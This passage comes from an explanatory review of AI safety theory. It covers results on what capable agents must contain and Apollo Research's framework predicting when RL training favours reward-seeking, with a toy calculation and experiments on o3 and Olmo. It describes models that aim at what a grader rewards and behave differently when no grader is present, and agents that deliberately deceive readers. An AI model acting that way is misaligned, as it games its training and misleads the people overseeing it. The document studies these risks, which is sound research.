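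A narrow specification can avoid this problem by covering only part of what people care about. For example, a rule that an agent may not write to certain files is easy to state and enforce, but an agent that obeys it can still give bad advice. Proving that the agent obeys the rule removes one possible failure, and users can see which failures remain.

### What competent agents must contain

Even without a model of the world, an observer may be able to infer something about an agent from how well it performs. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) asks what must exist inside capable agents and what guarantees people can have in controlling them. The first part of the series starts with the first question.

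Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that certain agents must contain a world model, meaning good estimates of how likely each next state is after each action. Their proof requires that the agent see the full state, use a deterministic policy and perform adequately on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks. Nayebi's theorem allows random actions and hidden parts of the state. It also requires low average regret instead of adequate performance on every goal, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and that of the best policy.

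The proof turns predictions into bets. Suppose two situations look the same now, but an outcome has a 90% probability in one and 10% in the other, and only earlier observations reveal which one the agent is in. If both are equally common, an agent that remembers the difference can win 90% of its bets, while an agent whose memory merges them wins only 50%, whatever it bets. Each merged case adds 0.4 to expected regret, so an average regret of 0.04 means that the agent merges the two situations in at most a tenth of cases. An outsider can infer this from the agent's score without inspecting the network.

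The conclusion covers only distinctions that the tasks reward. A thermostat controls the temperature by comparing it with a set point, and Nayebi shows that success at such one-step goals does not require a world model. Similarly, the halving policy works for a range of growth factors, so its success does not show that it contains an estimate of the true factor.

The theory requires more of an agent that faces a mixture of tasks. For example, an animal that has to find both food and its way home may need to remember a predator that has gone out of sight, because the danger affects both tasks. Nayebi compares the role of such lasting internal variables to part of what emotions do. He also proves that if two agents have minimal solutions to the same tasks, their internal states correspond, although the correspondence may be complicated.

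These results could help an observer test an unfamiliar agent for predictive knowledge, but they do not limit how the agent uses that knowledge. An agent that can predict which messages will deceive a reader could use that ability either to avoid deceiving the reader or to do so deliberately. A safety guarantee would also need a result about the agent's choices.

### Predicting what training instils

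Other researchers try to predict which choices reinforcement learning will favour. Tests of existing models are of limited help with this. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explains its shift towards theory in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) by saying that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

One trait of particular concern is reward-seeking, in which a model thinks about what its grader will reward and acts accordingly, instead of just doing the task. Such a model can earn the same score in training as one that just does the task, but behave differently later, for example when no grader is present. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts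 that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, derives a similar hypothesis from a toy model. A simplified version fits into a hand calculation. Suppose a small share of a model's attempts use reward-seeking, which succeeds 60% of the time in every environment. The others use skills specific to one environment. These succeed 50% of the time at first and improve by one percentage point per round of practice in that environment, until they also reach 60%. Each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by the ratio of the two success rates:

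new odds = old odds × (reward-seeking success rate / specific-skill success rate).

With one environment, the specific skill catches up after ten rounds, and the odds stop changing. If training is split evenly among ten environments, each specific skill gets a tenth of the practice and needs 100 rounds to catch up. Reward-seeking gains in all ten environments throughout. The table shows reward-seeking's share of attempts after 100 rounds.

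| Environments | Initial share 0.1% | Initial share 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.75% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 41% |

In the fuller model of *Physics of RL*, the number of environments a trait needs to take over grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity. The initial share also matters in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. It describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training most strongly reinforces what the model already does often.

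The result holds only if reward-seeking gives an initial advantage, or improves quickly enough to gain one, and if what the model learns about reward-seeking in one environment carries over to the others. In the hand calculation, if the specific skills carried over equally well, they would catch up after ten rounds in total, and the extra environments would make no difference. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that practice at one approach does not improve the other. It proposes testing these assumptions on small language models in which researchers can measure or set the initial advantage and the amount of transfer. Van der Weij and colleagues have since checked their framework on actual training pipelines.

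Experiments on reward-seeking have given mixed results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models had different training, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that reinforcement learning does not always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking.

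Other theories predict the course of training instead of a particular trait. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the most important part of the weight changes evolves almost linearly, which let them predict later changes from early ones across 13 language models and 10 algorithms. Their method extrapolates the final weights from a short initial stretch of training, which speeds up training by a factor of up to 2.5 and retains more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

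Training does not always progress so smoothly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret. In a grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. An extrapolation made before such a step could miss it. Even a nearly correct forecast of the weights may be wrong about a property with a sharp threshold. In the doubling system, a forecast gain of 1.02 is 3% above an actual gain of 0.99, but the loop is stable at 1.02 and unstable at 0.99.

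If van der Weij and colleagues are right, a company that adds many new training environments should look harder for reward-seeking, and may be able to change the training before the trait becomes common. But predicting how often a trait occurs does not identify the situations in which it will appear. If 0.26% of attempts are reward-seeking, as in the first row of the table, an agent that makes a million attempts will seek reward in about 2,600 of them, and the calculation does not limit the harm any of those attempts could cause. By contrast, the proof for the halving policy covers every starting state and every growth factor in its range, and an engineer can measure the factor to check whether the proof applies.
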